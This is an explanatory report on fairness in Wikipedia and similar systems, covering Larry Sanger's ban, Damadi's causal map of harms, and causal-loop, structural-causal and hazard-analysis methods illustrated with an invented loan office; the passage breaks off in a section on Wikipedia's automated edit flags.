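Larry Sanger helped found Wikipedia in 2001, left in 2002 and has since tried to launch several rivals. He now campaigns against what he regards as its left-wing bias. In 2025 he published "Nine Theses" on reforming the site. According to Gizmodo's *One of Wikipedia’s Cofounders Banned From the Site Over Influence Campaigns*, the theses included ending decisions by consensus, allowing competing articles on the same subject and letting the public rate articles.

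Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia has a political tilt. In a 2018 paper, the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats, but the difference shrank as editors revised an article more. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, and per word the two were about equally biased. The study measured bias by similarity to politicians' language, and this comparison can't show which wording was more accurate.

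In 2026 Sanger proposed a WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a volunteer group organised like Women in Red. While editors were debating whether to recognise it, he linked to the discussion for his 91,000 followers on X. Wikipedia's rules forbid canvassing, which means selectively inviting people likely to take one side. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*, an administrator had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

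On 22 June 2026, editors banned Sanger. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the closing statement, which cited clear consensus that he had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. The statement also recorded many editors' concern that he was encouraging people to expose the identities of anonymous volunteers. Ban discussions should last at least 72 hours, but an administrator blocked Sanger before the time was up. The block was lifted, and a second administrator reimposed it about ten hours later.

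Sanger called the process a kangaroo court, with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he wrote that a few hundred anonymous people use vague rules to dominate the site, and that some of them are probably paid. He cites known cases of paid editing by public relations firms, but he has no evidence that administrators took money and says anonymity makes it impossible to know.

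Ilyas Lebleu, the administrator who had warned Sanger, told 404 Media that Sanger was trying to turn an open community discussion into a pseudo-legal trial. Gustafson argues that the ban was for canvassing, not for his opinions, and that the proposed project would not have justified a ban. The Wikimedia Foundation told Gizmodo that volunteers develop and enforce the policies through open discussion, and that it makes no editorial decisions. Randy Kryn, an editor commenting on the report by Bri and colleagues, thought that a short block would have been enough and that people had punished Sanger for what they feared he might do.

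Sanger's critics have the better case on canvassing. Campaigns for women's biographies also recruit outsiders, but mainly to write articles, which other editors can then check against the rules. Sanger invited a sympathetic audience into a debate on whether to recognise his own project. His complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because the people who accuse an editor can also vote on the ban, and the outcome depends on who turns up. Jankowski and colleagues found a similar weakness in how rules became official.

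A proposal that leading administrators reveal their names would make decisions easier to trace, but it could also reduce the number of people willing to make them. Repressive governments have sent volunteer editors to penal colonies, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Women who already avoid some work for fear of harassment would have another reason not to take part.

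### Fairness to groups, viewpoints or sources

Ford and Wajcman, the ADL and Sanger all object to a process that gives a narrow set of people power over what everyone reads, but they disagree about what that process should treat fairly. Ford and Wajcman are concerned with groups of people, such as women, whose knowledge the system undervalues. Sanger is concerned with viewpoints, and he proposes competing articles so that each side has its own page. Wikipedia's policy is to treat published sources fairly by giving each view space in proportion to its support in reliable ones.

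The Anti-Defamation League's criticism is harder to classify because it combines two complaints. The organization says editors broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy, so it is asking for better enforcement of the existing standard. It also objects to how Wikipedia portrays Jews and Israel, which is a complaint about representational harm. Its opponents could make the same kind of complaint on behalf of Palestinians.

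In November 2025, two of these standards came into conflict over Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide", which described the genocide as a fact. Wales, who has no special authority over content, thought this violated neutrality. According to Wilmot, he suggested noting that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had either used or rejected the term. Editors who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence thought it justified a conclusion. They were angry, and one told him to show his work and argue his case like anyone else.

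Accepting oral testimony would raise a similar conflict. It could help people whom publishers have ignored, but it would also make organised campaigns harder to resist.

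## How is a map of causes and harms drawn for Wikipedia?

The causes of unequal coverage affect one another. Hostile arguments can put women off editing, for example, and the people who remain write both the articles and the rules. Damadi and Davoust combined such links in a causal network of harms. This diagram connects causes to observed patterns, such as the shortage of women's biographies, and connects those patterns to harms. The researchers drew the links from published research and their own reasoning, not from new tests of cause and effect, so the diagram is best read as a set of hypotheses.

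### From papers to arrows

Damadi and Davoust's 2023 paper covered 75 studies of Wikipedia. Damadi's thesis raised the number to 86, and the 2026 review by Damadi and Davoust covers 196 studies of Wikipedia and several other kinds of platform. The method has five steps, which Damadi describes in the thesis:

1. He searched two databases of academic papers, Scopus and Google Scholar, for work published up to December 2023. He combined the names of platforms with words such as "bias", "unfair" and "discrimination" and collected 622 papers, 213 of them about Wikipedia.
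2. He kept papers that describe bias against particular people or social groups, and dropped those about statistical or cognitive bias. This left 196 papers, including the 86 on Wikipedia.
3. For each paper, he noted what the researchers considered a problem and whom it affected, then merged similar problems. The shortage of women's biographies and the shortage of links to them, for example, both became the under-representation of a group's members.
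4. He matched each pattern with the kinds of harm defined by Shelby and colleagues.
5. He listed the causes that researchers had proposed and drew the arrows. Solid arrows stand for links documented in earlier research, and dotted arrows for links that he and Davoust believe exist but had not seen anyone else state explicitly.

A solid arrow means that the link appears in earlier research, which may have tested it or only suggested it. An auditor can therefore use solid and dotted arrows to see who proposed a link, but not how well anyone has tested it.

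The second step also removed papers about breaches of Wikipedia's own policies, including its neutrality policy, and papers on slanted text that named no affected group, so the map leaves out much of the dispute over political slant. The third step makes the diagram readable but can hide differences between causes. The notability rule, for instance, affects who gets a biography but does not determine how many other articles link to that biography.

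### What the map contains

The thesis describes five patterns and separates social causes from institutional ones, meaning Wikipedia's processes, rules and software. The table below follows the text of the thesis and marks the links that Damadi calls conjectures.

| Pattern | Social causes | Causes within Wikipedia's control | Other patterns that contribute | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low participation by a group | "Self-exclusion", such as lack of time or confidence | Unwelcoming atmosphere (also a social cause); poorly designed interface | Over-policing; missing interests (conjecture) | None directly |
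| Missing people | None listed separately | Notability rules; deletion of articles | Low participation, both directly and through its effect on the notability rules (the second is a conjecture) | Representational; quality-of-service |
| Missing interests and perspectives | Society's biases, which can lead editors to remove other groups' views | None listed | Low participation | Representational |
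| Biased portrayal | Society's biases, the main cause | None listed | Low participation, because fewer members of the group correct the articles | Mainly representational |
| Over-policing of users without accounts | Patrollers' expectation that these users make worse edits | Patrol tools that show who has no account | None listed | Allocative; quality-of-service |

Most of the causes given for women's low participation come from a 2011 blog post by Sue Gardner, a former executive director of the Wikimedia Foundation. Gardner gave nine reasons why women don't edit Wikipedia, and Damadi condensed them into the three causes in the first row. He notes that other studies in his review also discuss most of them.

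"Self-exclusion" is an unfortunate name for the first of these causes. It covers women who choose not to edit, but also women who have no time to edit because they do a disproportionate share of the housework. Ford and Wajcman object to explanations that blame the problem on women themselves, and their objection applies to this label. It could lead a reader to conclude that Wikipedia has nothing to change, although a shorter or simpler editing task might suit someone with little free time.

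The atmosphere belongs in both columns because it consists of people's attitudes and because Wikipedia can set and enforce rules on how editors treat one another. Of the three causes of low participation, Damadi considers the interface the only one that technical changes can directly fix.

Low participation contributes to three of the other four patterns in the map, though it is not a harm in itself. A change that brought in more women could therefore, in principle, affect most of the map.

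### One path from end to end

One path starts with the conflict among editors and ends with harm to women who are not on Wikipedia:

Unwelcoming atmosphere → fewer women edit → fewer biographies of women → representational harm

The evidence differs for each arrow. The surveys and interviews for the first arrow are direct evidence that conflict puts some women off, but they do not measure how many more women would edit if the arguments were friendlier.

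The second arrow depends on an assumption. Damadi supposes that women are more likely than men to want to write about women, and reasons that a community with fewer women will therefore produce fewer such biographies. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how differently women and men choose their subjects. Suppose every editor writes the same number of biographies. Let *w* be the share of editors who are women, *a* the share of women's biographies that are about women, and *b* the same share for men's. The share of all new biographies that are about women is then:

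*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

In the invented figures below, 20% of the biographies men write are about women, and a recruitment campaign raises women's share of editors from 15% to 25%.

| Share of biographies by female editors that are about women | New biographies about women before the campaign | After the campaign | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 3.0 points |
| 25% | 20.75% | 21.25% | 0.5 points |

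The same campaign has six times the effect in the first case, but the map would show the same arrow for both. Venus's results for economists suggest that the effect may be small in some fields. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that volunteer projects add missing biographies of women directly, so coverage can also improve without a change in who edits.

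The last arrow follows from the definition of representational harm that Damadi uses, which includes leaving a group out of an encyclopedia. It therefore isn't a causal claim in the same sense as the other arrows. More data on editors would not settle a dispute about it, because the dispute would be about what counts as harm.

Low participation could also lead to missing biographies through the notability rules, which active editors shape. Damadi conjectures that members of a group neglected by newspapers would notice that press coverage is a poor test of importance and would push for a different one. If few of them edit, the rule is more likely to stay as it is. Jankowski and colleagues' findings about who makes the rules support this conjecture, but also suggest that recruiting new editors would not be enough unless they gained influence over the rules.

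### A loop that may reinforce itself

Damadi's other main conjecture turns part of the map into a loop. If few women edit, Wikipedia will have fewer articles on subjects that interest women. Women who notice this may decide the site was not made for them and stay away, so coverage of those subjects will remain poor.

A loop does not necessarily produce endless decline. Suppose 100 women stop editing, and the resulting gaps in coverage discourage another 20. If each later round is also one-fifth the size of the one before, the total loss is:

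100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 125

If each round is four-fifths the size of the one before, the total is 500. The loop adds a quarter to the original loss in the first case, so an auditor could almost ignore it, but it causes most of the damage in the second. The loop would also work in the other direction, so a successful effort to recruit women or improve coverage would bring further gains. Nobody has measured whether the loop exists on Wikipedia or, if it does, which case is closer.

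One finding counts somewhat against a strong loop. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020), by researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, cites research in which the gender gap was larger among contributors than among readers. If missing subjects were the main thing keeping women away, they would probably discourage reading about as much as editing. The larger gap among contributors suggests that there are obstacles in editing itself, or that some readers don't know they can edit, and the cited research proposed telling female readers that they can. Damadi's map cannot make this distinction because it counts both reading and editing as participation.

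Testing the loop would also require a list of subjects that interest women, which is harder to make than a list of biographies. The studies in Damadi's review either relied on stereotypes or took subjects from magazines aimed at women and men. One found that editors nominated articles presumed to interest women for deletion slightly more often. But neither method fits a woman who edits articles about chemistry or football. A better test would follow newcomers after a campaign improved one subject area, and compare how many women joined there with how many joined in similar areas that the campaign did not cover.

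### How far would a change reach?

Damadi argues that the links justify looking at a social machine as a whole, because a change aimed at one pattern will probably affect others. The map allows a rough comparison of three kinds of change.

| Change | First effect | Other patterns it could reach | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the editing interface easier to use | More members of a group take part | Missing people, missing interests and biased portrayal | The interface was keeping them out, and they choose different subjects or notice different faults |
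| Accept a wider range of evidence of notability | More people qualify for biographies | None | The new evidence exists for overlooked people, and volunteers write about them |
| Correct biased wording in articles | Fairer portrayal | None | Editors do not restore the old wording or add more of the same |

Improving the interface reaches the most patterns, but that doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a failure at any step along the way blocks the benefit. For a better interface to lead to more biographies of women, more women must start editing, keep editing, write about women and get those articles past other editors.

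Changing the notability rules would address missing biographies more directly and does not depend on recruiting anyone. It would not change how articles portray women, and its effect could be small if volunteers ignored the newly eligible people. Correcting portrayal alone has the narrowest reach. It is worth doing because it repairs the articles that readers see, but it leaves in place the social biases and low participation that can produce more articles with the same problems. Damadi's own proposal, an automated redesign of Wikipedia's categories, mainly addresses portrayal, so according to his map it is unlikely to bring in more editors or produce more biographies.

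The comparison also depends on the map having the right arrows, and at least one plausible arrow is missing. In the map, the editing interface affects coverage only by changing who participates. But software can also change what existing editors work on. *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms* (2023) examines SuggestBot, a program that recommends articles to Wikipedia editors, and points out that what people edit depends largely on what they happen to discover. A program that treats past edits as a complete record of someone's interests can therefore magnify self-focus bias, a community's tendency to write about what is already close to it.

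For example, an editor who found Wikipedia through an article on a football club might edit only football articles and then receive suggestions for more of them, even though they might have been just as willing to write about female scientists. If the map had an arrow from recommendation software to missing people and interests, some technical changes would look more promising, because they could improve coverage even if the mix of editors stayed the same.

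### How well do the arrows hold up?

The map is limited by the research behind it. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* describes causal evidence on what drives Wikipedia's gaps as scarce, and says that researchers understand little about how the gaps interact. Collecting more papers doesn't solve this if most of them measure differences without testing causes. For example, Field and colleagues, whose study of matched biographies is in Damadi's review, set out to measure bias in articles regardless of its origin. They discussed possible sources, such as the publications that editors rely on, only briefly as motivation for the work. A map-maker can cite their study to show that a difference exists, but not to prove what caused it.

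In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) define bias more strictly, as an unjustified direct causal effect. If reviewers decline more drafts about women only because newspapers have written less about women, gender affects their decisions indirectly, through press coverage. By this definition the reviewers are not biased by gender, although the outcome may still be unfair. If reviewers decline more drafts about women than about men with identical press coverage, gender may be affecting their decisions directly. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs data on the drafts and their sources as well as a count of missing biographies.

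The Signpost (2021) made a similar point about Francesca Tripodi's study of deletion. It accepted that a disparity can be evidence of gender bias, but only if the analysis deals properly with causal relations and other factors that could explain the difference. The same point applies to the map, which shows deletion as one way people come to be missing from Wikipedia. Damadi also misreports the study slightly. He writes that 25% of deleted biographies were about women, but Tripodi's figure was for biographies nominated for deletion, many of which survive. Such mistakes are easy to make when summarising dozens of papers, and a diagram can hide them because readers see the arrow without the original number.

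The arrows also don't show how strong each effect is, and some may combine opposite effects. For example, the patrol tools that show which users have no account also flag suspicious edits, and the field study *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) found that such flags can make moderation fairer to those users in some settings. A single arrow from the tools to over-policing would leave out this benefit. Marking each link with a plus or minus sign, as Lam does in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, would require the map-maker to separate the two effects.

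Finally, because the map refers to "a group" without naming one, it doesn't show how few groups researchers have studied. Nearly all the Wikipedia papers concern gender. The table compares them with the papers on online marketplaces such as Airbnb and Uber. Some papers appear in more than one row.

| Group or attribute | Papers on Wikipedia (86 in total) | Papers on online marketplaces (26 in total) |
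|---|---|---|
| Gender | 81 | 13 |
| Culture, geography or nationality | 44 | 2 |
| Race | 2 | 13 |
| Users without accounts | 3 | 0 |
| Sexual orientation | 1 | 1 |
| Disability | 0 | 1 |

These numbers measure researchers' attention, not the amount of bias. Damadi and Davoust suggest that gender bias is easier to detect because text contains explicit markers of gender, such as pronouns. Marketplaces often display photographs, which makes race easier to study there. None of the 196 papers examined bias against transgender or non-binary people. Damadi says the causes of low participation by groups other than women are not well studied and conjectures that they are similar, giving language barriers as an example, so even the first row of the map is largely guesswork for those groups.

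The over-policing row has a related gap, because nobody knows how many users without accounts are women or belong to ethnic minorities. An auditor can trace a path from the patrol tools to harm against these users, but cannot extend it to women's low participation without finding out how many of them are women.

### What an auditor can do with it

Even without measured strengths, the map is useful for designing an audit. Suppose an auditor finds that language editions of Wikipedia with more female editors also have more biographies of women. Because the map includes society's biases as well as participation, the auditor should consider whether both have a common cause before concluding that female editors caused the better coverage. In a country with greater equality, women may have more time to edit and newspapers may write more about women. The auditor could instead follow the same editions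 over time, or compare subjects that had a recruitment campaign with similar ones that did not.

The map can also help to decide what to measure when Wikipedia changes something. After a change to the editing interface, a count of new accounts would cover only the first link in the map. Covering later links would require records of how long the newcomers stay, which subjects they choose, and whether other editors keep their work. If more women join but coverage does not improve, these records would show where the expected effects stopped.

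Damadi suggests another use, which is to treat a bias found against one group as a reason to look for it against others. For example, an auditor could extend the existing comparisons of biographies, links and wording to disabled people, whom none of the Wikipedia papers covered. The results might differ, and collecting the data would be harder because articles do not mark disability as consistently as gender. But the auditor would start with specific questions and a list of possible causes to test.

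## What other methods trace harm through a system of people and software?

The Wikipedia map records which causes might lead to which harms, but not how strong each effect is. Three other families of methods go further. System dynamics traces effects that influence their own causes. Structural causal models divide a gap between groups into parts. Hazard analysis identifies dangerous decisions and missing feedback among the people and machines in a system.

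An invented office that lends to small businesses can illustrate all three. A scoring tool rates each applicant's credit record as high or low. A human reviewer reads the score and the application, then approves or refuses the loan. Reviewers may overrule the tool, and a manager sets the reviewers' rules. The office approves 61% of men and 49% of women. The disparate impact ratio is 0.49 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.803, so the office narrowly passes the four-fifths rule.

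### Loops that widen or narrow a gap

System dynamics combines diagrams with computer simulation. The modeller takes ideas about what affects what from research, records or interviews and draws them as a causal loop diagram. Each arrow has a plus sign if, other things being equal, a change in the first quantity moves the second in the same direction, and a minus sign if it moves the second in the opposite direction.

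Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, give an example about lending that suits the loan office. Payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher average brings the group more loans, and so more borrowers. Since some borrowers repay and others default, the office has two loops:

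Borrowers → (+) payments → (+) average score → (+) loans → (+) borrowers

Borrowers → (+) defaults → (−) average score → (+) loans → (+) borrowers

The modeller classifies a loop by counting its minus signs. A loop with an even number, including zero, is reinforcing, because a change returns in the same direction and adds to itself. A loop with an odd number is balancing, because the change returns reversed. Payments therefore create a reinforcing loop, and defaults create a balancing one. The reviewers may add another reinforcing loop, even if the tool were perfect. If they have seen few women repay business loans, they may trust female applicants less and approve fewer of them, so they will see even fewer women repay.

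Whether a gap grows depends on the strength of the loops, which the signs in the diagram don't show. Suppose women's average score is 20 points below men's, the reinforcing loops add 15% to the gap each year, and the balancing loop removes 5%. The gap then grows by 10% a year and reaches about 32 points after five years. If the reinforcing loops instead add 5% and the balancing loop removes 15%, the gap shrinks to about 12 points over the same period.

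To find out which case applies, the modeller turns the diagram into a simulation of stocks, which are quantities that can grow or shrink, and flows, which add to stocks or drain them. If the office has 1,000 female borrowers, and in one year 200 more women receive loans, 150 finish repaying and 30 default, it will have 1,020 the next year. A computer repeats such sums for every stock, and the modeller can change a lending rule to see the effect. The results depend on what the model leaves out. In Martin and colleagues' version, people who repay or default leave the system and have no further effect on it. That would be a poor assumption for the loan office if women who default apply again later with damaged credit records.

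Lam uses three recurring patterns of feedback loops to explain why gaps between groups last. In "success to the successful", a group that gets more loans at the start builds better records and so gets more loans later. In "limits to success", a constraint slows the leading group, giving the other a chance to catch up. In "shifting the burden", a quick fix relieves a problem but draws effort away from a slower, more lasting remedy. Lam applies this last pattern to affirmative action, arguing that approving loans for people who are not creditworthy would lead to defaults and then to demands for more help, while fewer people would work on improving creditworthiness itself. Lam concludes that ignoring group membership may do more to close gaps in the long run, but accepts using it to correct scores that overestimate someone's risk.

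This conclusion rests on diagrams, since Lam did not simulate or estimate the effects. Martin and colleagues' diagram contains a link that could lead to the opposite conclusion, because a loan also gives someone the chance to raise their score by making payments. Approving more of the women the office refuses would improve their records if most of them would have repaid, but harm them if most would have defaulted. The office could find out by approving a random sample of applicants just below its usual standard and following their repayments.

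### Letting affected people help draw the diagram

A diagram can include only the links that someone thought of. Martin and colleagues illustrate this problem with US healthcare software meant to find patients with complex needs. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need. Black patients had spent less because they had poorer access to care, so the software tended to miss those who were seriously ill. Martin and colleagues think involving Black patients in planning the software would probably have prevented the mistake.

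In community-based system dynamics, people who live with a problem help to define it, draw its feedback loops and decide which changes to try first. The organisers also teach participants to use the method themselves, instead of treating them only as sources of information. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) adds that participants should be able to negotiate what fairness means in their own setting.

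At the loan office, women who run businesses might say that they never applied because the office had refused their friends. The modeller would then add an arrow with a minus sign from refusals to applications. The office could not find this link in its own records, which cover only people who applied.

Researchers have used the method in work on maternal and child health, food supply, mental health and alcohol abuse. Its use for fairness in software is still a proposal, and Martin and colleagues report no trial of their own. Participants' experience is good evidence that a link exists, but weaker evidence of how common or strong it is. People who have time to attend workshops may also differ from those who don't.

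### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how its value depends on other variables and on chance. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use such models to split a gap between two groups into three parts. The auditor first sorts the variables into four sets:

- the protected attribute, here gender
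- the outcome, here approval
- mediators, which gender may influence and which influence the outcome, here the credit score
- confounders, which are associated with gender although gender does not cause them, here age

The auditor does not need to know how several mediators affect one another, or several confounders, which makes the diagram much easier to draw. The other input is a record of all these variables for each applicant. At the loan office, the records show these approval rates:

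| Score and age | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, under 40 | 20% | 25% |
| Low score, 40 or over | 30% | 35% |
| High score, under 40 | 70% | 75% |
| High score, 40 or over | 80% | 85% |

Half of the women and 60% of the men have high scores. 40% of the women and 60% of the men are 40 or over, and score and age are unrelated within each sex. These figures produce the overall rates of 49% and 61%. In every row, men have an advantage of 5 percentage points. A high score adds 50 points to anyone's chance of approval, and being 40 or over adds 10. The gap of 12 points therefore splits as follows:

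Direct part (same score and age, different gender): 5 points

Indirect part (through the score): (0.60 − 0.50) × 50 = 5 points

Spurious part (through age): (0.60 − 0.40) × 10 = 2 points

Plečko and Bareinboim divide the gap between the office's approval rates, 49% for women and 61% for men, by imagining changes to how women are treated and scored. If reviewers treated the same women as they treat men, the women's rate would be 54%, which gives the direct part. If the women also had the scores they would have had as men, it would be 59%, which gives the indirect part. The last 2 points arise because the male applicants are older, and changing a woman's gender would not change her age. The parts simply add up here because each advantage is the same for everyone. If a high score helped men more than women, the sizes of the direct and indirect parts would depend on which change came first. Plečko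 and Bareinboim suggest averaging the results of both orders.

The split is useful because each part needs a different response. The direct part points to the reviewers, even though the office as a whole passes the four-fifths rule. The indirect part points to the scoring tool or to women's credit histories. It is not necessarily unfair, since a lender can argue that the score predicts repayment. The method lets an auditor exempt variables that the law accepts as a business necessity, but the auditor must justify the exemption.

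Auditors cannot tell from the overall gap alone which part of the system is responsible. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with a simplified model of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In the model, men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, and applying to one raises anyone's chance of admission by 70 points. Since 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the entire gap is indirect, arising from which departments men and women apply to. A university that ignored departments and gave men a 14-point advantage would have the same overall gap.

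Even a gap of zero can hide effects that cancel out. In another of their examples, a company hires accountants using a test. Women do better than men of the same age, but the female candidates are younger, and younger candidates do worse. Each effect is 14 points, so the overall gap is zero. If older women left the profession by choice, this may be acceptable, but if adverse circumstances drove them out, it may not be. Direct effects can also cancel out. If a firm favours men by 20 points among younger candidates and women by 20 points among older ones, the average direct effect can be zero, and the auditor has to split the results by age to see the differences.

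An office that adjusts its decisions until the totals match may only be offsetting one unfair effect with another. Plečko and Bareinboim applied three standard fairness algorithms to the COMPAS data on reoffending. All three substantially reduced the overall racial gap but did not reliably remove its direct, indirect and spurious parts.

### Where the split runs into trouble

The causal diagrams behind this method cannot contain loops, which Lam regards as their main limitation. At the loan office, a refusal this year leads to fewer payments and a lower score next year. If the same reviewers refused women unfairly in the past, some of the 5 indirect points result from earlier direct discrimination, but an auditor with only one year's data would attribute them all to the score.

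An auditor can partly solve this by giving each year its own variables, so that this year's decision affects next year's score. This requires records of the same people over time, including those the office refused. Plečko and Bareinboim recalculated the three parts for each year from 2010 to 2020 in a simulated university, where one year's admissions influenced the next. They did not address the harder problem of designing decisions that stay fair over time, which they left to future work.

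Human reviewers pose a different difficulty because they often act on things that nobody records. Suppose 40% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants have a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if they cannot, and a guarantor raises the chance of approval by 20 points. Guarantors would then account for (0.40 − 0.15) × 20 = 5 points, which is the whole measured direct effect. If the office does not record guarantors, the auditor will wrongly conclude that reviewers favour men with otherwise identical applications. Conversely, if women more often bring detailed business plans, and reviewers reward these without recording them, the true direct effect is larger than 5 points.

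Unrecorded causes can also affect the score. Family wealth, for example, might help someone build a good credit record and also impress a reviewer. Plečko and Bareinboim show that when a mediator and the outcome share an unmeasured cause, the same data can fit more than one value of the indirect part. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, so the auditor would have to measure wealth or make further assumptions.

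### Can a model change someone's gender?

Critics object that these calculations assume an applicant's gender or race can be changed while everything else about her stays the same. A woman's gender may have shaped her education, her career and how other people interpret the same facts about her. For example, a reviewer might attribute a two-year break from work to childcare in a woman's application but to failure in a man's. On this view, no male version of the same applicant exists, so the question of how the office would have treated him has no clear answer.

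Plečko and Bareinboim reply that nobody proposes to change a person's gender. The imagined change has a precise meaning within the model and is used to separate the routes by which a gap arises. They also acknowledge that treating gender as binary is a simplification. Their reply shows that the calculation is coherent, but not that the model describes gender correctly.

The objection is easier to answer for the direct part, because an auditor can change what a reviewer believes about an applicant's gender. Lam cites an experiment in which employers discriminated against applicants with Black-sounding names, even though their résumés were the same as those of applicants with white-sounding names. The loan office could run a similar test by changing only the names on applications. The objection has more force against the indirect part, because no experiment can give a woman the credit history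 she would have had as a man. It is safer to read those 5 points as the share of the gap associated with differences in credit scores, and to investigate separately why the scores differ.

### Looking for unsafe decisions

Safety engineers have to deal with accidents in which no single part fails. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers before they do harm, and engineers have used it in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe its four steps. At the loan office they might go as follows:

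1. **List the losses to prevent.** The team considers everyone with a stake in the system. The office might refuse a woman who would have repaid, or lend to someone who cannot repay.
2. **Draw who controls whom.** The manager gives reviewers rules and targets, reviewers decide on applications, and an analyst adjusts the scoring tool. The team also draws the feedback each of them receives. The manager sees total lending but not refusals by gender, and nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.
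3. **Find unsafe control actions.** These are instructions or decisions that could lead to a loss, including failures to act.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The team writes a scenario for every unsafe action, which may involve software, people or both.

For the third step, the team checks four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

| Problem | Example at the loan office | Possible cause |
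|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts when they should | A reviewer accepts a low score that comes from an error in a woman's credit record | The screen shows the score but not the reasons for it |
| Someone acts when they should not | A reviewer overrules the tool and refuses a woman with a high score | The reviewer takes a career break as a sign of unreliability |
| The action comes at the wrong time | A reviewer approves a loan after the applicant has lost the premises she wanted to rent | Reviewers ask women for extra documents, and there is no deadline |
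| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A temporary second check on part-time businesses, which women more often run, continues for years | The manager gave nobody the job of ending it |

The analysis produces a list of requirements. For example, the screen must display the main reasons for a low score, and the manager must receive monthly figures on overruled scores by gender. The team needs no data on past decisions, so it can start before the office uses the tool. But the analysis does not estimate how often an unsafe action happens, so the manager could not use it to predict whether a new screen would remove all 5 points of the direct part or none of them.

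Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list how each part or step could fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. FMEA resembles a component test, and some practitioners interviewed for the study noticed that it gave them no systematic way to think about how people and software interact.

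### What practitioners thought of it

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a surgical technique as the example for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten. Participants talked through how they would apply the steps to a system they knew, but none carried out an analysis.

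Their first impressions were favourable. Many liked starting with the people affected and what they could lose, and one researcher said a systems approach helped reveal several places to intervene. They also liked the checklist of ways an action could be unsafe.

Participants also had doubts. Some found it hard to decide where the system ended, and one ethicist warned that a control diagram would use inadequate stand-ins for social life. Others expected trouble inside their companies, which reward product teams for launches. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person. Participants thought STPA would need more training and coordination than FMEA, and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before adopting it. The interviews left too little time for proper feedback on the fourth step.

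The study is therefore evidence that STPA appeals to specialists, not that it finds or prevents unfairness. Engineers with launch deadlines might have been less enthusiastic than people whose job is to look for risks. An earlier study of eight practitioners, which Rismani and colleagues cite, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied STPA and FMEA in a case study of text-to-image software, a very different setting from an office where people review each decision.

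Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. Their example is software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis might make it slightly safer, but wouldn't answer the objection to automating the task. The same problem arises on a smaller scale at the loan office, where a team could make every step of a high-interest loan safer without asking whether the office should offer it.

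### Choosing and combining the methods

| Method | Data needed | Does it estimate the size of effects? | Feedback loops | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | Knowledge of how the system works | No, only their direction | Central to the method | Modellers, and affected people in the community-based version |
| System dynamics simulation | Starting values and rates of change | It calculates them from rates that need evidence of their own | Central to the method | The same people, with someone who can build simulations |
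| Structural causal split | Individual records of group, outcome, mediators and confounders | Yes, if the diagram is right | Only if each period has its own variables | Mainly analysts, with experts to check the diagram |
| STPA | A description of roles, rules, decisions and feedback | No | Covers control and feedback, but not growth over time | Staff from several teams, and affected people if the team invites them |

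The loan office could use the methods in sequence. Hazard analysis is a sensible first step because it needs the least data and can reveal what the office fails to record, such as guarantors and reviewers' reasons. With a year or two of better records, an auditor could split the gap and be more confident in the direct part. A simulation could then use those estimates to predict whether fairer reviews would also narrow the gap in credit scores as women built up longer repayment records. Business owners could check the diagram at each stage. The full sequence would take several years, and a mistake in the first diagram could carry through to the last prediction.

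An office with less time could focus on directly testing the link it most doubts. If it doubts the reviewers, it could change the names on applications to see whether their decisions change, or compare their decisions on nearly identical cases, only some of which the software flagged, as researchers have done with Wikipedia's automated flags.

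## Do automated flags make human moderators more or less fair?

Damadi's map of Wikipedia includes a link from patrol tools to over-policing, the extra scrutiny of editors without accounts. Researchers can test this link because one tool flags edits whose scores pass a fixed threshold, so nearly identical edits on either side of it are treated differently. One such test found that flags narrowed the gap in how often patrollers undid edits by registered and unregistered editors, but this was because patrollers undid more edits by registered editors rather than fewer by unregistered ones. A later study found much smaller effects.

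### What a patroller sees

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) reports that English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day. Edits go live before anyone reviews them. Patrollers look through a running list called Recent Changes, where each line shows the article, the size of the change and the editor's name. Until late 2025, people who edited without logging in appeared under their IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. A registered editor's name appears in red if the editor has no user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Patrollers therefore learn something about who made an edit before they see what it changed.

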